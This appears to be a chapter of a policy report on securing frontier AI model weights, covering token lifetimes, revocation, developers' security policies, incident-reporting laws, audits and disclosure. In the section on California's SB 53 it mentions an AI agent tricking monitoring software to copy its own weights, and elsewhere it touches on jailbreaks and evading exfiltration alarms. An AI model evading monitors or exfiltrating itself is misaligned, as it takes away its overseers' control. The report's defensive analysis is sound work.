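| Short lifetimes | The many leaked keys that still worked years later | A thief who uses a key within minutes |
| Permissions for each task | An agent tricked into misusing its user's access | An agent that finds someone else's password |
| Vendor accounts limited to named models | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, if the contractor's job was to test it |
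| Identity checks | Many of the 24,000 false accounts | A verified customer who resells access |
| Revocation | Any of the stolen or shared credentials, once someone noticed | Whatever the intruder did before then |

The vendor's permissions look like the best place to have intervened in the Mythos incident. Each of the vendor's workers should have had a personal account that gave access only to the models they were evaluating and expired when the work ended. None of them could then have used a new model until someone added it to their account. Limiting each account to the vendor's own computers would have made sharing less convenient, but the contractor could still have typed in friends' questions.

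Separate limits also contain a break-in at a supplier. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an intrusion reached some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through outside business software. Anthropic shut off the access the same day and said that nobody had reached customers' messages, source code or weights. The article does not say whether the intruder used stolen credentials, but either way, software that manages sales contacts does not need access to the weights.

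Revoking one person's access can mean cancelling many credentials. Suppose the serving engineer whose token was stolen has a password, three open sessions, two API keys and four agents with tokens of their own. Resetting the password leaves the API keys and agent tokens working, and on some systems the open sessions too. The security team needs a list that connects every session, key and agent to the person responsible, so that it can cancel all ten credentials together.

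Some tokens also keep working after the team cancels them. To save time, a server may check only a token's signature and expiry date, and not whether a central list still shows it as valid. If a stolen token has an hour left when the team cancels it, the thief can keep using it for that hour. Over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection, that is enough time to copy 450 GB, more than a complete 4-bit version of the developer's model. With a five-minute token, the thief would get at most 37.5 GB. The weight store receives only about one request a minute, so the developer can easily check the central list every time.

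## What developers promise, what laws require and what outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot see how long a developer's access tokens last, how quickly it cancels them or how many people can copy its weights. So customers, regulators and the public depend on what the developer chooses to publish and what the law makes it disclose.

Developers' public security policies consist mostly of controls and security levels, which are much weaker evidence than test results. A policy might state a control, such as "two people must approve access to the weights", but the rule may have exceptions. If it claims a level, such as "our security meets SL3", readers need to know who judged it. An example of a test result is "a hired team with employee logins spent eight weeks trying to copy the weights and failed".

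### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

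Anthropic's ASL-3 standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, it announced that it was activating the standard.

Anthropic explained that the danger it had in mind required many people to use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. A jailbreak may be the likelier cause, but a single thief who posts the weights online also permanently gives many people a model without safeguards.

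The most detailed public list of Anthropic's controls is a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still displays on its page of policy updates. Many of the controls were already in place when the company wrote it. They include:

- several clearance levels, with separate permissions for each role;
- research tools that work without direct access to the weights;
- temporary access to the weights, for which a person needs a hardware key, a justification and an employee's approval;
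- fake weights as decoys;
- regular searches of offices for listening devices.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it also said that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how much protection it gives. Copying a 1 TB model would take about six weeks at 1 GB an hour, but only ten hours at 100 GB an hour.

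The policy changed more fundamentally in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The mention of SL4 is therefore not a claim about the company's present security or a promise about its future security.

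Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing, but a weaker one against many security measures, because a company can let fewer people copy its weights without stopping its research. The strictest measures do slow research, so competition matters there too.

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. For the industry as a whole, it recommends going further, with controls that would restrain even a malicious employee with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive.

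Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. Under the new approach, a developer should make a strong argument that its security is good enough. This lets the company replace outdated measures, but it makes the policy harder to check. An auditor can check whether two people approved each copy of the weights, but experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong. The policy also changes often, with five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone who relies on a promise should note which version it comes from.

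### The other large developers

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels more directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, it presented these as recommendations for the whole field. Because SL2 does not cover insiders, a developer could follow the recommendation for a model that helps with weapons and still have little protection against its own staff.

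OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described controls such as least-privilege access and independent security audits for models it classed as highly capable. xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta promised to give access to unreleased frontier weights only to people "whose job function requires" it. In February 2025 it added that only a core group of researchers would have access to high-risk models, and only a small number of experts to critical-risk models. Neither "core group" nor "small number" can be compared with RAND's ceiling of 20 people who may make copies.

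Some of the few public test results come from uninvited attackers. The Indian Express reported that in July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the confined environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

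In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the intruder had accessed some business contacts and basic account records. Nobody has reported that either group reached any weights. Both break-ins are stronger evidence about security than a policy document, but only for the route the attackers took.

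### What a developer must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" in the definition, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this provision, a developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a complete model unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

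The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the deadline does not close the gap, because it applies only to incidents that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

Under one part of the definition, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer might therefore have to report an AI agent that tricked the monitoring software to copy its own weights, but not a human thief who copied them the same way.

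Legislators narrowed the California bill before passing it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. These changes limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, although contractors may have access to restricted models, as the Mythos Preview incident showed.

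New York's law followed California's. As first passed in 2025, the RAISE Act covered unauthorised use of a model and "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of its weights, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Developers would have had to report any such event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report.

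Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the state senate passed, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and uses the same definition as California. The signed law kept that deadline, and reports go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

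The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about theft. Companies sign it voluntarily to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter requires a developer to define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. The developer must also report any serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it.

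| | Refused attempts | Theft of weights, with nobody hurt | Theft of weights that leads to an injury | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No report | No report | Report | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | No report | No report | Report | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No report | No report | Report | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | No report | Report | Report | 5 days |

Suppose the hypothetical developer discovers on 10 March 2027 that someone has copied its final weights. Under the EU code, its first report is due by 15 March. On 5 November it learns that a criminal has used the stolen model to injure someone. It would then have to report to New York and Illinois by 8 November and to California by 20 November, eight months after it discovered the theft, when the thief could already have passed on any number of copies.

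If an intruder reaches the weights but takes nothing, the three state laws again require a report only if someone is hurt, and the EU code requires one only if the breach is serious. Based on what has been reported, Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview would not count as critical safety incidents in any of the three states. Other laws, such as those on stolen personal data, may still require a company to notify the people affected.

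Legislators could have required developers to report every confirmed theft of weights without generating too many reports, because such thefts are rare, serious and easy to define. There is still a case for a narrow definition, since a duty to report every unauthorised login might send a state office thousands of reports about expired tokens and forgotten passwords.

### What a developer must publish

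Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. In all three states, the framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It therefore has to address the company's own staff as well as outside hackers. The lists of required subjects do not mention training data.

New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Neither state sets a minimum level of security. A developer could satisfy California's requirement by promising two-person approval for each copy, or by promising only regular staff training, as long as it kept that promise.

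All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might break this rule if it offered "two million attempts blocked" as proof that its weights were safe, knowing that most of the refusals came from customers over their usage limits. It could try to rely on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

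The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin. In Illinois, the maximum is $3 million for violations after the first, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer may worry more about losing customers if an embarrassing incident becomes public, but the incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

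The public will instead get yearly summaries with anonymous, combined figures. California's first is due 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California reports no incidents involving weights, readers will not know whether nobody stole any, nobody noticed a theft, or a theft caused no injury.

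### Audits, reviews, certificates and ratings

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. Under the senate's text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the full versions of documents that the developer redacts for the public, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

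The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Under the law, each company writes its own framework, so a developer that makes modest promises can pass more easily than one that makes ambitious ones. The law also does not require the auditor to attack the system. An audit could confirm that the hypothetical developer has a rule limiting who may copy its weights, and that its records show the rule being followed, without discovering an unprotected copy on another server.

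Anthropic has arranged two kinds of outside review. About once a year, it commissions a review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review expressly excludes outcomes. The second kind covers the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, which describe its safeguards and how well they work. Outside experts must review a report if it both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that remove information readers need to judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

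These experts receive a nearly complete report and may publish any disagreements with it, including over whether the redactions were reasonable. This would give the public an opinion better informed than one it could form from the redacted version. But the experts review a document the company wrote, and the policy does not require them to test the controls described in it.

Certificates are hard to compare because they follow different standards. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) noted that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various standards, including NIST's catalogue, RAND's report on weights, the accounting profession's SOC 2, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A certificate also covers only the systems named in its scope. A SOC 2 report on a company's chat service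 may be useful to a customer worried about private messages without covering the computers used to train the company's next model.

Independent ratings can put pressure on companies that publish little. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, grades developers mainly on public documents and their answers to a survey. Such an index can show that a company has no published policy on insiders, but readers cannot easily tell from it whether a company's security is as good as its description. A company that protects its weights well but writes little about how it does so may get a poor grade.

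### How other industries enforce security

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked for lessons in US industries that already have compulsory or widely used security rules. Their cases included nuclear power stations, chemical plants, electricity networks, health records and payment cards. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

They found that a working system needs an organisation with the authority and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for those who fail to comply. If any of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps. Government agencies run the systems for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health records, while the payment card industry sets its own rules.

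By this standard, the clearest weakness of the state AI laws is the second element, because each developer writes its own security requirements, whereas a nuclear operator cannot choose how well it must protect its fuel. The state laws all have penalties and name an office to receive reports, and Illinois adds an auditor.

Mitch and colleagues proposed three compliance systems for AI, and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings are their own judgements.

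| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval required before federal agencies may use a developer's models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with voluntary help from government | Low | Low | Low |

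The first option would give outsiders the best evidence. Government inspectors would visit, official teams would try to break in, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations or publish its failures. The other two options would rely on regular scans for known flaws and periodic outside audits. Companies that did not want federal contracts could ignore the second option, and any company could decline to join the third.

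Strict rules could also slow American developers while foreign rivals carry on, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Mitch and colleagues recognise that AI also lacks the record of harm that would help a regulator decide how much security is enough. They conclude that the choice depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers think the models are. Someone who expects a stolen model to help kill thousands of people will accept much stricter rules than someone who expects it to help a competitor sell software.

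### How much detail to disclose

Publishing more would let outsiders compare developers and notice when one weakens its protection. Outsiders know that Anthropic excluded more insiders in 2025 only because the company logs its changes. Mitch and colleagues also note that competition gives developers a reason to cut corners on security, particularly if they think others are doing so. A company that could see its rivals' results would have less reason to assume they were cutting corners.

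Developers reply that details help attackers, and some details clearly do. If a company announced that it installs urgent security updates within seven days, an attacker would know how long a newly discovered flaw was likely to stay open. A list of the servers holding decoy weights would make the decoys useless. California, New York and Illinois therefore let developers remove information that would endanger their security, if they describe what kind they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

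The danger of disclosing a control depends on its type. An alarm that goes off when someone transfers more than 50 GB in a day becomes much weaker once thieves know the threshold, because they can take 49 GB a day instead. A cable that physically cannot carry more than 50 GB a year protects the weights just as well after the company publishes its capacity. Developers can be more open about limits that do not rely on secrecy, and outsiders should be more suspicious when a company refuses to disclose them.

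A company can also keep information from its own staff. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance received the complete version of its Risk Reports. Since then, Anthropic has guaranteed that version to at least 200 employees, and the others get one with a few redactions. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some information was sensitive enough that fewer people should have access to it. The change reduces the number of people who could leak the complete report, but also the number who could notice an error in it.

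Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish a count of blocked attempts or measures of exposure, such as how many people can copy the weights, and the three state laws do not require either from any developer. The exposure measures would be more useful than the count. The hypothetical developer could report that between 20 and 50 people can copy its final weights, that it once took 30 days to end someone's access, and that an outside team with employee logins failed to extract the weights in eight weeks. A customer or regulator could compare these figures with last year's and ask why ending access once took a month, while an attacker would learn little about how to get in.
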